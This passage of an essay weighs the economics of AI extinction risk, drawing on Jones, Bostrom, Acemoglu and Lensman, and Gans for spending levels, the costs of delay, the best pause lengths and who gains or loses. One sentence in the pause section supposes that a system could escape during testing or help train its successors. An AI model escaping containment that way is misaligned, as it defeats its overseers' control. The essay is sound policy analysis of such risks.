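Two officials who agreed that the chance was 10% could therefore disagree about what to do. One who expected preparation to work fairly well would prepare, while one who expected it to achieve almost nothing would choose the ban. The ban's effectiveness matters just as much. A ban that removed only 20% of the harm because companies abroad ignored it would be worth imposing only if the chance were above 25%, and it would never be better than effective preparation.

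### How much is a lower risk worth?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses the values that governments put on lives instead of invented units. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person.

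In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction over the next ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. By comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of output to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

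Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. In his main example, spending would not be worthwhile if it could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half.

These results are a strong argument against dismissing precautions as too expensive, but they do not show that any particular precaution works. Nobody has measured how much each dollar spent reduces the risk, so Jones had to assume a range of values.

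His main results give no weight to future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They think democratic governments cannot base policy on the interests of all future people, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

### What a delay costs in lives and income

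About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that anyone weighing a delay in AI has to count these deaths. AI could not prevent all of them, but suppose a ban on automating research set medicine back by two years, and the delayed treatments would have prevented one death in ten. The ban would then result in about 12 million additional deaths.

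The world has about 8.2 billion people, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. Counting only lives, the two-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered that risk by more than about 0.15 percentage points. If the treatments would have prevented every death during those two years, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 1.5 points.

A delay also costs income. If AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, people's incomes would be about 2.6 times today's after ten years. If the faster growth started two years late, their incomes would be 14% lower than that, which is a large loss, but still about 2.2 times today's.

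### How much risk could faster growth justify?

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones imagines an AI that raises incomes by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so using the AI is worthwhile. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, and society should stop using the AI immediately.

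Even at a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should eventually stop, because a year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra income as they get richer. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income improved life by the same amount, they would continue for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under another common assumption, that well-being has an upper limit, they would stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have accepted a total risk of about 4%.

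Jones also considers a single gamble, in which people either accept a one-time risk of extinction or never use the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. The two columns correspond to values of 2 and 3 for risk aversion, a number that says how fast extra income loses its value:

| What AI brings if it succeeds | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
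| Unlimited income at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and a life expectancy of 200 years instead of 100 | 29.0% | 26.5% |

The prospect of longer lives greatly increases the risk worth accepting, while even unlimited wealth barely increases it, because extra years of life do not lose value as extra income does. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends mainly on medical advances, and on benefits that people could not get more safely by waiting.

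Bostrom reaches even higher figures by assuming a larger medical gain. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it immediately would then increase average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. He leaves out future generations and notes that his analysis does not by itself imply a particular policy.

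Both calculations compare using AI with never using it. Jones acknowledges that a delay might be better if safety research could lower the risk in the meantime. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, but many people consider the chance of extinction worse.

### How long to wait for safer AI

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also estimates how long a delay should last if AI becomes safer with time. Suppose that superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing everyone today, and that research reduces the remaining risk by 10% a year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of being saved by about 2 points. The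 best delay in this case is about eight months. It rises to 9.4 years if the initial risk is 50%, and falls to zero if the risk is 5%.

The best delay depends heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year because a constant rate of that size gives people 40 more years on average. The actual rate is about 0.76%, based on 170,000 deaths a day worldwide. Using that rate in the same formula would lengthen the best delay in the 20% case from eight months to about 11 years. Allowing for people growing older while they wait would shorten it somewhat. With the actual death rate, Bostrom's basic model supports much longer delays than he calculates, provided that safety research keeps making progress.

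He expects the fastest progress just after developers have built a highly capable system, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favors reaching that point quickly and then pausing before full deployment, for about four to sixteen months in many of his scenarios. This supports a prepared halt more than an early ban on research. But a pause before deployment could come too late if the system escaped during testing or had already helped to train its successors inside the company.

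Others would slow the spread of AI through the economy. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a new technology that raises growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses, which some industries could not then give up. They assume a 20% initial chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Each year without one lowers the estimated chance, which falls to about 8% after 20 years. The best policy in the model is to start with the least dangerous uses and expand as confidence grows.

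In one example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, but almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. More powerful technology calls for more caution because it would do more damage in a disaster. When growth is rapid, a short delay also gives up less relative to the long-term gains. If the possible damage is small, the result reverses, and more powerful technology is adopted faster.

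Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt a new technology too quickly when they do not bear all the harm it causes. One of their remedies is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries for a time and let other industries choose whether to use it. The same reasoning supports restricting automated AI research rather than office tools. However, years without serious harm from today's AI may be little evidence that a future superintelligence would be safe.

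The economist Joshua Gans finds that holding companies liable after harm occurs works better in many situations than restricting them in advance, but liability would come too late if the harm were extinction.

### Keeping a later ban possible

The illustrative calculation treats preparation and a ban as alternatives, but a government can prepare now and ban later. Suppose preparation gave enough warning to impose the ban in time in half the cases where an explosion was coming, with no false alarms. An immediate ban would then be the better choice only if the probability of an explosion were above about 21%, instead of 12%. If the warnings always came too late, the threshold would stay at 12%. The value of preparing now and banning later therefore depends on indicators that work, officials with the power to act on them, and the government expertise that Winter and Bullock want in place first.

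Imposing a ban and lifting it later also preserves some choice, unless the ban becomes permanent by default. Bostrom warns that if research on chips and methods continued during a pause, AI could advance more abruptly once the pause ended. And if people came to see an early pause as pointless, they might refuse to support another when it was needed.

Either policy risks permanent losses, whether extinction or the deaths of patients during a delay. A single figure for harm combines these with recoverable losses, so a government might reasonably give up more to avoid an irreversible loss than that figure alone would justify.

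### Who gains and who loses

People's interests also conflict in ways that averages don't show. Someone who is 80 or seriously ill may not live long enough to benefit from AI that arrives ten years late, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer version. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are hard have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Jones expects poorer people to accept more risk for growth, because extra income is worth more to them.

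People's views also depend on how dangerous they think AI is. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he replied to Bostrom, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

The owners of AI companies would receive an unusually large share of the profits from moving fast, while people everywhere would share the danger, including those in countries with no say over the companies. A ban would protect people everywhere, but the delay would most hurt those waiting for a cure.
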